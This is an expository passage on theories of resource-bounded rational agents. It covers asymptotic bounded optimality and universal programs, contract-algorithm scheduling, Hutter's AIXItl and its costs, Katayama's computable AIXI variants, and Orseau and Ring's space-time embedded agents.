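For a sorting program, making the machine *k* times faster has the same effect as allowing *k* times as much time. Russell and Subramanian explain in a footnote that they had to apply *k* to the machine's speed because their programs control their own running time and trade it off against decision quality, so one cannot simply let them run *k* times longer.

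Suppose a program plans a route while a taxi waits with its meter running, and stops after 20 seconds because more planning would cost more than it gained. If it were allowed 40 seconds, it would still stop after 20. Forcing it to continue would add to the fare and override its decision about when to stop, which the definition is supposed to evaluate. On a machine twice as fast, the program does the same planning in 10 seconds, and the wait costs half as much.

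One could also slow down the whole environment by a factor of *k*, including the meter and any deadline. This is a less realistic version of Russell and Subramanian's proposal, as they say, because a designer can buy a faster computer but cannot slow down the traffic.

### One program for every deadline

An ABO program may suit only one deadline or one cost of time. Russell and Subramanian therefore look for a *universal* program, which is ABO for a family of value functions that differ only in how utility depends on time. Changing the taxi's rate or the distribution of deadlines produces such a family. Fixed deadlines, fixed time costs and stochastic deadlines also form a single family in their model, because all three use the same measure of action quality.

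They adapt a construction that Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein had published in 1991 for unknown interruption times. The designer chooses a time ε shorter than the running time of any program that does something, and finds an ABO program for each of the fixed deadlines ε, 2ε, 4ε, 8ε and so on. The universal program, *l*<sub>U</sub>, runs them one after another, with a test after each to determine whether to stop:

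$$
l_U = [\,l_0 \cdot l_1 \cdot l_2 \cdots l_j \cdots\,]
$$

In the example with three rules, the fastest rule takes 2 seconds, so ε can be 1 second. The universal program then begins as follows:

| Deadline (seconds) | Best program | Finishes on M after (seconds) | Finishes on 4M after (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | *r*<sub>1</sub> | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | *r*<sub>1</sub> | 4 | 1 |
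| 8 | *r*<sub>3</sub> | 11 | 2.75 |

Rule *r*<sub>2</sub> never appears because it is too slow for the 4-second deadline and worse than *r*<sub>3</sub> for the 8-second one. The second run of *r*<sub>1</sub> adds no value.

On a machine four times faster, the agent has an action of quality 0.2 after 0.5 seconds and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds, the universal program is worth

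$$
(0.275 - 0.05)\times 0.2 + (1 - 0.275)\times 0.7 \approx 0.55
$$

compared with 0.25 for the best sequence on the original machine. Most of this gain comes from the hardware. The best sequence would be worth about 0.58 on the faster machine, so the universal program gives up about 4% there. On the original machine it would do much worse than the best sequence, with a value of 0.16, because *r*<sub>3</sub> would finish a second after the last possible deadline.

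### Where the factor of 4 comes from

Suppose a rival acts on M at time *t*, after the deadline 2<sup>*j*−1</sup>ε but no later than the next one, 2<sup>*j*</sup>ε. The program *l*<sub>j</sub> has at least as much time as the rival, so its result is at least as good. Because the deadlines double, *l*<sub>j</sub> takes less than 2*t*. The universal program first runs all the programs with earlier deadlines, which together take less time than the deadline for *l*<sub>j</sub>. The total is therefore less than 4*t*, so a machine four times faster has the result ready before *t*. If ε is 1 second and the rival acts after 5 seconds, the deadline for *l*<sub>j</sub> is 8 seconds. The universal program finishes running *l*<sub>j</sub> within 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds on M, or 3.75 seconds on the faster machine.

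This reasoning assumes that each *l*<sub>j</sub> is the best program for its deadline on M. If it is only ABO, it may need a machine *k*<sub>j</sub> times faster to do as well, and the overall factor becomes 4 times the largest *k*<sub>j</sub>. Lemma 6 gives the general result that, on a machine at least that fast and in sufficiently complex environments, the universal program's worst-case performance profile never falls below that of a program that is ABO for one particular value function. The lemma requires a largest *k*<sub>j</sub>, because no constant would cover every deadline if the necessary speed-ups grew without limit as deadlines lengthened. In the three-rule example every *k*<sub>j</sub> is 1, and a machine 2.2 times faster is enough to match any sequence of the rules at every moment.

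Research on contract algorithms, whose running time must be set in advance, explains why the construction doubles the deadlines. A scheduler can run such an algorithm repeatedly, for longer each time, and keep the last completed result. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2020) defines the penalty for this as the extra processor speed needed to match a single run with the right time limit, so it plays the same role as *k*. If each run is *a* times as long as the one before, the penalty is *a*<sup>2</sup>/(*a* − 1). Doubling gives 4, while growth by a factor of 1.5 or 3 gives 4.5. Slower growth uses too much time on short runs, and faster growth makes the wait for the next result too long.

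*Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* proves that 4 is the lowest possible penalty on a single processor, according to *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002). Under very mild assumptions, only doubling schedules reach 4, according to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025).

A prediction of the deadline can reduce the penalty. The scheduler can adjust the lengths so that one run ends at the predicted moment. The penalty is then 2 if the prediction is exact and at most 4 if it is wrong. Angelopoulos and Kamali point out that even a tiny error can bring the penalty back to 4, because the interruption may come just before that run ends. They suggest ending the run a little before the predicted moment. With a margin of 10%, the penalty is about 2.2 if the prediction is exact, and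 no higher if the interruption comes up to 10% early. *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings* (2025) extends the approach to predictions that improve while the schedule is running.

Using more processors also lowers the penalty. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the minimum is about 2.6 with two processors and 1.4 with ten, and that it approaches 1 as the number of processors grows. These figures are for the speed required of each processor, and ten processors do ten times as much computing as one. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* gives the best schedules for several problems on several processors.

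Russell and Subramanian also built universal programs for the simulated mail sorter. This time they used a flatter accuracy curve, on which a network running for 6 seconds reads about 70% of zip codes correctly. For every arrival rate they tried, the universal program on a machine four times faster had higher throughput and accuracy than the bounded optimal sequence on the original machine, which confirms the guarantee. They did not compare the two programs on the same machine, so the result does not show how much throughput or accuracy the universal program gives up there.

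### Knowing when to stop

Each program in the universal sequence has a successor with a longer deadline, so the agent needs a way to know when to act. With a stochastic deadline, a warning signal called the herald is enough. By Theorem 10, the universal program is ABO for every distribution of deadlines if it stops when the herald arrives.

There is no such signal when a taxi is waiting. The right time to stop depends on the cost per second, and the universal program has no information about that cost. When utility depends on time in a fixed, non-random way, Russell and Subramanian give the program an *aspiration level*, the worst-case quality that an ABO program for the particular value function has reached on M when it acts. The universal program stops at its first result of at least that quality, which by Lemma 6 comes no later than the other program's action. By Theorem 9, for every value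 function of this kind, the universal program is ABO when given a suitable aspiration level.

With the three rules and a time cost of 0.05 per second, the best program on M is *r*<sub>3</sub>, so the aspiration level is 0.7. On a machine four times faster, the universal program reaches this level after 2.75 seconds and earns about 0.56, compared with 0.35 for *r*<sub>3</sub> on M. At a time cost of 0.12 per second, the best program on M is *r*<sub>1</sub>, so the level is 0.2. The universal program stops after half a second and earns 0.14, compared with −0.04 on M. It would have earned 0.37 if it had continued until *r*<sub>3</sub> finished. The aspiration level is enough for the theorem, but it can make the agent stop too soon on the faster machine.

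Someone also has to work out the level for each value function, which requires knowing how well an ABO program for that function would do. The stopping rule differs across the family, even though the sequence of programs is the same.

### What the constant can hide

Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an ABO program for a nontrivial environment and machine "unless *k* were enormous", but the definitions put no limit on *k*. Suppose a chess program searches every line of play to the end, against an opponent who never makes a mistake. On a machine 10<sup>50</sup> times faster, it would move in time, and no rival could score higher. It is therefore average-case ABO in this environment, although it loses on time on any real machine.

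The worst-case definition is stricter, but only if the problems can become arbitrarily complex. A program that sorts a list by trying every possible order may have to try about 3.6 million orders for ten items and more than 10<sup>18</sup> for twenty. No constant speedup can make up for this if the lists can be of any length. But if no list had more than twenty items, every program would satisfy the definition with *n*<sub>0</sub> set to twenty, because there would be no harder problems to test it on. Russell and Subramanian therefore assume classes of environments with unlimited complexity.

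They also assume "a suitable measure" of that complexity without providing one. The number of items is an obvious choice for sorting, but driving through a city has no equally obvious measure. Their own example does not help, because in their model of rules the quality of an action depends only on the rule's running time, so the worst case and the average case are the same.

Large constants are a familiar problem elsewhere in the theory of general problem solving. *2006* (2007), a survey of AI's history and prospects, describes a search algorithm by Hutter that is almost as fast as the fastest solver for any well-defined class of problems, apart from an additive constant. The survey adds that this constant, which big-O notation hides, may be too large to ignore in practice.

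The universal program also requires all the value functions in a family to rank actions in the same order at all times. Delay can make every action less valuable, but it cannot change which one is best. Driving can violate this requirement. Turning left may be the best action as a car approaches a junction and a disastrous one two seconds later, after the car has passed the turning. A program can still be ABO in such an environment, but the doubling construction does not provide a way to find one.

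Where the restriction holds, Russell and Subramanian hope to use universal programs as parts of larger agents, with one program's output serving as another's input. The designer then has to divide the available time among the parts. If the parts form a tree in which each has a limited number of branches, an algorithm that Zilberstein and Russell published in 1993 does this in a number of steps proportional to the size of the system. Doubling the total time allowed then produces a universal program for the whole agent. This program is compared only with other ways of combining the same parts, so an agent built from better parts might still outperform it by any margin.

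Russell and Subramanian also speculate that ABO designs would remain good over a wide range of machine speeds and environments. They expect this to fail for very small machines, where a slight change in speed can alter the best design, and for machines powerful enough to compute classically optimal decisions in time.

Another way to weaken bounded optimality is to compare a program only with known programs. Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, accepts bounded optimality as the right goal but argues that designers usually can't prove a program meets it. Das proposes using the best known program and testing it on problems as realistic as possible. This standard compares programs with equal resources, whereas ABO allows the program a faster machine. But an ABO proof also covers programs nobody has written yet, and Das's standard leaves open how much better one of those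 might be.

Das also notes that an agent with many tasks may have to be less than bounded optimal at each, because the tasks share its resources. ABO is easier to satisfy here, because an agent that divides its time evenly among ten tasks works on each at about a tenth of full speed, and a machine ten times faster makes up for that.

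## AIXItl: choosing each action among all short, fast programs

Hutter treats learning from little data and computing quickly as separate problems. He counts this separation among the key insights that made an elegant theory of intelligence possible, because it let him work on the first problem without worrying about the second. AIXI, his solution to the first, should learn in very few cycles, however long it needs to calculate between them. But no computer can run AIXI, a limitation that Genewein and colleagues call "the big crux". AIXItl is Hutter's answer to the second problem.

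Hutter illustrates the separation with RSA, a widely used cipher. Anyone can encrypt a message with a public number *n*, the product of two large primes, but decrypting the message requires the primes. A program that finds them by trying every possible factor of *n* is only a few lines long. If AIXI has observed *n*, it needs very little further information to decrypt the message, and he calls decryption easy for AIXI in this sense. On a real computer, the same program would run for far longer than the age of the universe if the primes had hundreds of digits.

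The best result Hutter could think of was an agent that takes at most *t* steps per cycle and is at least as intelligent as every other agent with the same limit. He says such an agent may not exist. A bounded optimal program always exists on a finite machine, because it only needs the highest average score. Hutter's agent would have to do at least as well as the others after every possible history, and it may be that no single program does this. He therefore looked for an agent that takes *c* · *t* steps per cycle, where *c* is a constant. Like the factor *k* in asymptotic bounded optimality, *c* allows extra computation so that one program can be guaranteed to do at least as well as a whole class of others.

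### The variant that Hutter dropped

An obvious way to make AIXI computable is to keep only environment models that are at most *l* bits long and take at most *t* steps. Hutter defines this restricted prior as

$$
\xi^{tl} = \sum_{\rho\,:\,\ell(\rho)\,\le\, l,\;\, t(\rho)\,\le\, t} 2^{-\ell(\rho)}\,\rho
$$

where each ρ is a model that gives the probability of any sequence of inputs, given the agent's actions. The sum is finite and every model stops in time, so an agent can calculate it and plan with it as AIXI plans with the full prior.

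Such an agent should do well if a short, fast model describes its environment accurately. Hutter thinks this is often true in classification, sequence prediction and function minimization. Chess is harder because the environment includes an opponent whose moves may take a lot of computation to predict. Hutter mentions the chemistry of biomolecules as another hard case.

Planning is a bigger obstacle, because the agent considers every possible sequence of actions and inputs over the next *h* cycles. With ten possible actions, ten possible inputs and *h* = 5, there are 10<sup>10</sup> sequences. Even an agent that knew the right model, and needed only 1 millisecond to evaluate it on each sequence, would take nearly four months to choose one action. An agent with the restricted prior would take about 2<sup>*l*</sup> times as long, because it has to evaluate every model.

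In return, Hutter expects the agent to outperform every planner that searches exhaustively with just one of these models. He calls such planners "completely uninteresting from a practical point of view". In chess, such a planner follows every line of play as far as time allows, and within a reasonable time it searches so little of the game that it plays very badly. Good chess programs save time by ignoring most lines of play, so the comparison does not include them. Hutter concludes that the agent would be useless in practice even if the factor of 2<sup>*l*</sup> did not matter.

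The restricted prior works better for pure prediction, which requires looking only one symbol ahead. A model of a binary sequence then takes about as long to run as a predictor based on it, so the comparison includes every short, fast predictor that restarts its calculation in each cycle. Hutter's remaining objection is that useful agents store results from earlier cycles and reuse them.

### Limits on the agent program

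After dropping the variant that limited the length and running time of environment models, Hutter applied the same limits in AIXItl to the candidate agent programs for choosing the next action. The universal prior still includes computable environments of every length and running time.

Many descriptions of AIXItl fit the dropped variant instead. LessWrong, a forum on AI and rationality, describes AIXItl as a version of AIXI that considers only hypotheses within the two limits. Katayama's *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) also treats the limits as restrictions on environment models. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) more accurately notes that Hutter considers limits on both environment models and policies, which are rules for choosing actions.

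The difference matters because a model of the environment and a program for acting in it can differ greatly in length and speed. The rules of chess fit into a short, fast program, but playing perfectly by searching through all possible games takes far too long. A program can play well and quickly by rules of thumb without containing an accurate model of its opponent. If it is short and fast enough, this program is among the candidates when the limit applies to agent programs, but not when it applies to environment models.

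AIXItl keeps all the candidate programs running and chooses among them again in every cycle, so it may follow one program for its first action and another for its second. An old post in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a collection of messages on Hutter's website, correctly describes AIXItl as a search through programs, but wrongly says that it finally chooses the best program and runs it.

### Programs that rate themselves

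The idea of running every short program goes back to the old joke that enough monkeys at typewriters will eventually produce Shakespeare. One of them will also produce an intelligent program, but somebody has to recognise it. Hutter's lecture slides *Universal Artificial Intelligence* say that picking the right monkey by hand would be cheating, because it would add the picker's intelligence, so an algorithm has to make the selection. Hutter's 2000 report introducing AIXItl, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, treats this as the difficult part of the construction and requires that the selection also take only a limited time.

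Ideally, AIXItl would rank the programs by expected reward under the universal prior. If *p* is a candidate program and *k* is the current cycle, this quantity is

$$
V_k^p = \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,[\,r_k + \cdots + r_m\,]
$$

where the sum includes every environment program *q* that agrees with the history so far, and the bracket holds the rewards that *p* would earn in that environment from now until cycle *m*. No computer can calculate the sum exactly, for the same reason that no computer can run AIXI.

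Hutter therefore requires each candidate to estimate its own future reward. In every cycle, a candidate outputs an action and a number *w*<sub>*k*</sub>, its *claimed reward*, and AIXItl carries out the action that comes with the highest claim. Without a further rule, a program could win every time by claiming a million. Hutter calls a program a *valid approximation*, written VA(*p*), if

$$
w_k^p \le V_k^p
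$$

in every cycle and after every possible history. A valid program never claims more reward than it can expect, though it may claim less. Katayama points out that AIXItl, unlike AIXI, needs rewards that are never negative. With that assumption, a claim of zero is always valid.

A program cannot calculate *V*, but it can approximate it from below. It simulates some of the environments for a while and adds up the rewards it would earn there, each multiplied by its environment's weight. The environments it has not simulated can only add to the total, so the program can claim the sum so far without overstating *V*.

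Suppose that only one cycle is left and the possible rewards are 0 and 1. A 10-bit environment program that fits the history rewards action A, and a 12-bit one rewards action B. A candidate that has simulated the first can choose A and claim 2<sup>−10</sup>, or about 0.00098. A candidate that has simulated only the second can choose B and claim 2<sup>−12</sup>, or about 0.00024. AIXItl chooses A. (The numbers are so small because Hutter does not divide by the total weight of the remaining environments, which would leave the ranking unchanged.)

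Suppose that a third environment program, only 9 bits long, also rewards B but takes too long for any candidate to simulate. Action B is then worth about 0.0022 and is the better choice, but AIXItl still chooses A unless some candidate can establish B's value in another way. Hutter notes that this is sometimes possible. For example, a short, slow program may compute the same digits of π as a longer, much faster one. A candidate that relies on a proof that the two are equivalent can include the slow program's contribution in its claim without running it.

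Good agents can satisfy the rule against overclaiming. Hutter describes a series of valid programs that run the approximation for longer and longer before they act, and their claims come arbitrarily close to the highest reward that any agent can expect.

Inspecting a program's past claims is not enough to show that it is valid, because the condition covers every history that might occur. AIXItl therefore accepts a program only if VA(*p*) has a formal proof no longer than a third limit, *l*<sub>P</sub>. This proof is easy for a program that, in each cycle, tries to prove that its current claim is not too high and claims zero if it finds no proof. The proof of validity then only has to show that the program always performs this check.

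### The algorithm step by step

Hutter gives the algorithm in nine steps:

1. List all strings of *l*<sub>P</sub> bits and read each one as a proof in a fixed system of formal logic. Keep those that prove VA(*p*) for some program *p*, and collect these programs.
2. Discard every program longer than *l* bits.
3. Modify the remaining programs so that any program without an output after *t* steps in a cycle stops, claims a reward of 0 and outputs an arbitrary action.
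4. Start the first cycle by setting *k* to 1.
5. Give every program the history so far, and let it continue from the point it reached in the previous cycle.
6. Find the program with the highest claimed reward.
7. Output that program's action.
8. Receive the next input from the environment.
9. Add 1 to *k* and return to step 5.

The first three steps happen only once, before the agent's first action. From then on, every candidate runs in every cycle, including those that have never been selected. Hutter keeps them all because a program that is poor at first may become the best one later.

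The history in step 5 has to include the actions AIXItl actually took. Suppose one candidate recommends moving a knight, but AIXItl follows another candidate and moves a bishop. In the next cycle, the first candidate has to plan from a position its own strategy would never have reached.

Step 3 prevents a slow program from delaying the others. Since a rating of zero is never too high, the modified program is still valid, and it can be chosen only if no other program outputs a rating above zero. Hutter's earlier version of the algorithm, in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, rates a late program minus infinity instead, so it loses to any program that finishes on time.

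### What Theorem 14 guarantees

To compare AIXItl with other programs, Hutter defines an *effective intelligence order*. One program is effectively at least as intelligent as another if its claimed reward is at least as high in every cycle and after every possible history. Many pairs of programs can't be ranked, because each has the higher claimed reward after some histories. The order makes sense only for valid programs, because otherwise a program could rank first by always claiming the highest possible reward, whatever actions it took.

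By Theorem 14, AIXItl is effectively at least as intelligent as any program *p* that is at most *l* bits long, takes at most *t* steps per cycle and has a proof of VA(*p*) no longer than *l*<sub>P</sub>. Such a program survives the first three steps of the algorithm, so every vote includes its claim. AIXItl adopts the highest claim, which cannot be lower than *p*'s.

The guarantee is stated in terms of the programs' claims, and a program with a lower claim may have a higher expected reward. Suppose one valid program has a claim of 0.3 but an expected reward of 0.9, while another has a claim and expected reward that are both 0.4. AIXItl follows the second and ranks above the first in Hutter's order, even though the first would earn more on average. The theorem also counts cycles, not the time they take, so the guarantee is useful only in a waiting environment, which doesn't change until the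 agent outputs its action.

Hutter's rough summary of the theorem is that if some or all AI problems have a computable solution, AIXItl is one. If some program could outperform human intelligence, AIXItl would too, though its computing time could be longer by a very large constant factor. Both statements hold only under the theorem's conditions. The program must rate itself as well as act, and there must be a sufficiently short proof that its ratings are valid.

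Hutter also wanted AIXItl to approach AIXI as all three limits grow. In 2001 he stated that its behaviour converges to AIXI's, but in 2003 he expected this only "in some sense". The later wording is safer because, if AIXItl's actions always settled on AIXI's, running it with ever larger limits would compute AIXI's actions by successive approximation. Leike and Hutter ruled this out for a standard version of AIXI with an endless future.

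### The cost of running every program

Theorem 14 also gives AIXItl's code length and running time. The code is very short, with length O(log(*l* · *t* · *l*<sub>P</sub>)), because only the three limits in it vary and each takes few digits to write. Running it takes far more memory, because it must store every candidate's state between cycles. The setup takes O(*l*<sub>P</sub><sup>2</sup> · 2<sup>*l*<sub>P</sub></sup>) steps, and each cycle takes O(2<sup>*l*</sup> · *t*).

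The factor of 2<sup>*l*</sup> is the number of strings of *l* bits, each of which might be a candidate program. If every candidate takes 1 millisecond per cycle and a single processor runs them one after another, the times are as follows:

| Length limit *l* | Equivalent in ordinary text | Number of candidates | Time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 2.5 characters | 1 million | 17 minutes |
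| 40 bits | 5 characters | 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 35 years |
| 100 bits | 12.5 characters | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> years |

What a 100-bit program can do depends on the machine that interprets it, but programs that play chess or recognise speech are normally many thousands of times longer. Even with a billion processors, each cycle at 100 bits would take about 40 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe.

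These figures assume that every string is a valid program. The proof search may leave far fewer candidates, but the search takes even more computation. A proof about a program has to include the program, so *l*<sub>P</sub> must be larger than *l*, and Hutter expects it to be much larger. If *l*<sub>P</sub> were 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, AIXItl would have to check about 10<sup>301</sup> strings. Checking each one takes on the order of *l*<sub>P</sub><sup>2</sup> steps, so the setup would need about 10<sup>307</sup> steps. Hutter remarks that AIXItl could find the factors of an RSA number once and for all during a long enough setup, but that no practical setup would be long enough.

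Hutter had hoped to reduce the factor of 2<sup>*l*</sup>, and his work on AIXItl led him to an algorithm for well-defined problems that replaces it with a factor of 5. The lecture slides describe how it works. The user supplies a program that computes the right answer, perhaps very slowly, and three processes share the computer:

- The first receives 10% of the computing time and searches through all proofs for other programs that give the same answers and have a known limit on their running time.
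- The second also receives 10% and calculates these time limits for the problem at hand.
- The third receives 80% and runs the program with the lowest limit found so far, for 1 step, then 2, then 4, and so on until it finishes.

Doubling the number of steps can take up to four times as long as a single run, as in Russell and Subramanian's universal program. The third process has only 80% of the computer, so the factor becomes 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5. The algorithm also needs time to calculate the limits, plus a constant amount of time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Hutter calls this constant "unfortunately even larger" than the factor it replaces.

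### Good programs that AIXItl can miss

One limitation Hutter lists, besides the computing time, is that AIXItl can recognise a good program only by its claim. A program might produce excellent actions quickly but need an unreasonably long time to justify them. Hutter doubts that, beyond a certain level of complexity, a program could find good actions without any kind of justification, but he accepts that the justification may not translate into a useful estimate of expected reward. For example, a chess player can justify a move by saying that it controls the centre of the board, but it is hard to turn that into a number that provably does not exceed the player's expected reward under the universal prior.

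A valid program may also have no proof of its validity in the chosen system of logic, or only proofs longer than *l*<sub>P</sub>. AIXItl discards such a program during setup, however good its actions are. Raising *l*<sub>P</sub> admits some of these programs, but each additional bit more than doubles the setup time.

Another difficulty is that AIXItl can abandon a strategy halfway through. A program might steer the environment towards a situation it handles especially well, and then another program might win the next vote. Hutter compares this to one chess player taking over from another, which is usually hard in the middle of a game but may be an advantage between games. He expects few problems in environments made up of separate episodes or loosely connected parts.

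Changing programs can make AIXItl earn less than the claim it acted on. Suppose one program begins a plan worth 10 and claims 8. In the next cycle, it has time to justify a claim of only 3, although the plan is still worth 10. A second program claims 4 for a different plan worth exactly 4, so AIXItl switches to it and earns 4. Neither program overclaimed, since each claim was no higher than what that program would earn if AIXItl followed it to the end. The validity condition does not cover what happens if AIXItl switches programs partway through. Theorem 14 still holds, because AIXItl had the highest claim in both cycles.

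Hutter compares the way AIXItl works to human thinking. A person considers several possible reactions, estimates the consequences of each within a limited time and chooses the one that looks best. Unlike a person, AIXItl requires a rigorous proof for every estimate and finds the proofs by blind search. Hutter thinks it needs more computing time than human thinking but doesn't choose worse actions. He suggests that genetic algorithms or better theorem provers might find good programs and proofs faster, although he thinks it will be very difficult to remove the factor of 2<sup>*l*</sup> and still compete with every short, fast program. He concedes that the construction in some ways only moves the problem of AI to another level, but he regards reducing the problem to a question of computation as progress.

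### Katayama's variants without a length limit

Katayama returns to the approach that Hutter dropped and tries to make AIXI computable by changing the environment models. He has to handle endless loops, an infinite number of programs, and real numbers, which may have infinitely many digits. Hutter's variant removes the first two obstacles by limiting the programs' running time and length. Katayama's agent, Unlimited Computable AI (UCAI), has neither limit.

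To avoid endless loops, Katayama writes the environment models in a language in which every program always finishes. Typed lambda calculi, a family of simple formal languages built from functions, have this property. For any time limit, a program in such a language can simulate a general-purpose computer that stops at that limit. The language therefore covers every model in the dropped variant and many others.

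The infinite sum is manageable because long programs have little weight. UCAI starts with the shortest programs and calculates each action's value digit by digit, only to the precision needed. Suppose two actions have values of 0.62 and 0.55 so far, and all the remaining programs together could add at most 0.05 to either. The first action must then be better, so UCAI can ignore the infinitely many remaining programs. Katayama's first theorem proves that an agent of this kind can calculate the value of any action to any desired precision.

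This method fails if two actions are exactly equal in value, because the agent would compare digits forever. Katayama solves this by lowering the weight of each environment program by a tiny random fraction, for instance less than one part in 2<sup>64</sup>. Exact ties between different calculations then have probability zero. His second theorem states that the agent can choose its action in finite time with probability 1. Ties are also one of the obstacles that Leike and Hutter found for AIXI. Katayama's random weights remove them, but his proof also relies on the restriction to programs that always finish.

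Katayama argues that this restriction matters little. The world can contain general-purpose computers, but it does not have to complete an endless calculation between actions. A model that finishes its computation in each cycle can still simulate such a computer over many cycles by storing the computer's memory as part of the environment.

In his paper's title, Katayama calls his variants more powerful than AIXItl, but he compares them with an earlier variant that limits environment models, which Hutter dropped. UCAI covers more environments than that variant. Hutter's final construction, however, already defines expected reward over all computable environments, including those whose programs Katayama's languages exclude. Katayama does not prove that UCAI would do better than the program that wins AIXItl's vote. UCAI also plans by looking ahead through every sequence of actions and inputs,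 and Hutter dropped the earlier variant because it did the same.

UCAI's running time is also harder to predict. Theorem 14 limits the number of steps in each AIXItl cycle, whereas Katayama says that the time his method saves depends unpredictably on the history. If two actions are very close in value, UCAI may have to run a great many environment programs to separate them. It can, however, meet a deadline by choosing at random among the actions still tied at the precision it has reached. Katayama believes, but does not prove, that UCAI would outperform AIXItl under a deadline, because it skips long programs whenever short ones are enough to determine the best action.

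### Approximations that run

In their textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) approximate AIXI with two faster methods, *context tree weighting* for learning and *Monte Carlo tree search* for planning. These methods change both parts of the variant that Hutter dropped, but they do not speed up AIXItl's vote among programs.

Context tree weighting replaces the set of all short environment programs with models that predict the next input from a limited stretch of recent history. According to Hutter's slides, it can combine all these models exactly in time roughly proportional to the length of the history. It does not have to run them one by one, so the factor of 2<sup>*l*</sup> disappears.

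Monte Carlo tree search then replaces the exhaustive look-ahead with a sample of possible futures. The agent simulates one future after another until its time runs out, favouring actions that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried. After each simulation, it updates its estimates of the actions' values. As the number of samples grows, these estimates converge to the exact values for the models it uses.

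Hutter's slides report experiments in which one such agent, without task-specific knowledge, learned to navigate mazes and to play tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker. The agent can fail in an environment whose next input depends on something much earlier in the history, because its models use too short a stretch of recent history. The slides list applications for this agent and a theoretical guarantee for AIXItl.

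## Agents computed by their own environment

Bounded optimality and AIXItl both limit an agent's computation, but both place that computation outside the world in which the agent acts. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring criticized both Russell's bounded optimality and the theory behind AIXI for this separation, which they compared to dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the physical world. They proposed a definition closer to physicalism, the view that the mind is physical. Under it, the environment itself carries out the agent's computation.

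The criticism applies differently to the two theories. Hutter gives the agent and the environment separate computing machines. Russell and Subramanian's model counts the time a computation takes, but nothing in the environment can damage the machine, add memory to it or change the program. Orseau and Ring call such agents immortal. They warn that an agent may take great risks if it does not recognise that something outside it could alter its memory or its computer.

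### The two accounts combined

Orseau and Ring begin by combining bounded optimality with a universal prior. In each interaction with the environment, the designer allows the program *t* steps of computation and *l* bits of memory, which must hold both its code and its working data. The program reads the latest observation and outputs an action and the program that will run next. This successor may be the same program with the new observation written into it, which is how the agent remembers, or it may be a more efficient program. If the computation does not finish within the limits, the machine uses default outputs.

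Let π<sub>k</sub> be the program that runs in interaction *k*, and *h* the history of actions and observations before it. The value of the program is

$$
V(\pi_k, h) = \sum_{a_k,\,\pi_{k+1}} \pi_k(a_k, \pi_{k+1} \mid o_{k-1}) \sum_{o_k} \rho(o_k \mid h\,a_k)\,\big[\,\gamma_k\,u(h\,a_k o_k) + V(\pi_{k+1},\, h\,a_k o_k)\,\big]
$$

The first sum averages over the program's possible outputs, because the program may choose at random. The second averages over the observations that could follow, and ρ gives the probability of each. Orseau and Ring suggest a universal prior for ρ, adjusted to include what people already know about the world. The *u* in the bracket is the utility of the history so far, a number between 0 and 1, and γ<sub>k</sub> is the weight of this interaction. The weights of all interactions add up to 1, which keeps the total finite. The last term is the value of continuing with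 the successor. The optimal agent starts with the program π<sub>1</sub> that has the highest value of all programs within the limits.

AIXItl has limits with the same names, but it applies them to each candidate program and then runs all the candidates. Orseau and Ring apply the limits to the selected agent itself, so their agent, unlike AIXItl, chooses each action within *t* steps. Their agent also does not need to claim a reward or prove that the claim is valid, because its value depends only on what would happen if it ran. A program that acts well but cannot justify its actions can therefore be selected, although AIXItl would not select it.

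The definition does not provide a way to find the best program. Orseau and Ring note that the definition is uncomputable, although its solution is a computable agent. With a universal prior for ρ, no computer can calculate the values exactly. But a best program still exists, as under bounded optimality, and like every other candidate, it runs within the time limit.

### Code that the environment can rewrite

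Next, Orseau and Ring move the agent's code and memory into the environment and call this *space embedding*. The program now only proposes its successor, and the environment produces the program that runs next, which may be the proposed program, a damaged copy or something else. For the moment, Orseau and Ring drop the limits on time and memory by imagining an unlimited computer outside the world that runs the agent's code and returns the result at once.

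The model then no longer needs separate actions and observations. An environment that can write to the agent's memory can put observations there, and it can read the agent's actions from the same place. If π′<sub>k</sub> is the proposal and *h* the history of programs and proposals so far, the value becomes

$$
V(\pi_k, h) = \sum_{\pi'_k} \pi_k(\pi'_k) \sum_{\pi_{k+1}} \rho(\pi_{k+1} \mid h\,\pi_k \pi'_k)\,\big[\,\gamma_k\,u(h\,\pi_k \pi'_k \pi_{k+1}) + V(\pi_{k+1},\, h\,\pi_k \pi'_k)\,\big]
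$$

An agent of this kind can, in principle, predict changes to its own code. For example, it could expect its human operators, who are part of the environment, to install new sensors or more efficient software. Orseau and Ring say that neither AIXI nor AIXItl can make such predictions even in principle. The environments in these agents' prior produce only observations and rewards, and cannot alter how the agent chooses its actions.

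Space embedding also means that no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. An environment that can read the agent's code could give no reward to one particular agent and full reward to all others.

### The environment as the agent's computer

The last change, *space-time embedding*, removes the outside computer. The environment now runs the agent's code too, so it also carries out the step from π<sub>k</sub> to π′<sub>k</sub>. In the formula above, a probability that depends on the environment replaces the factor π<sub>k</sub>(π′<sub>k</sub>). Both halves of each interaction are then steps of the environment, and Orseau and Ring merge them into one. Their final definition is

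$$
\begin{aligned}
\pi^* &= \operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1)\\
V(\pi_{<k}) &= \sum_{\pi_k \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_k \mid \pi_{<k})\,\big[\,\gamma_k\,u(\pi_{1:k}) + V(\pi_{1:k})\,\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

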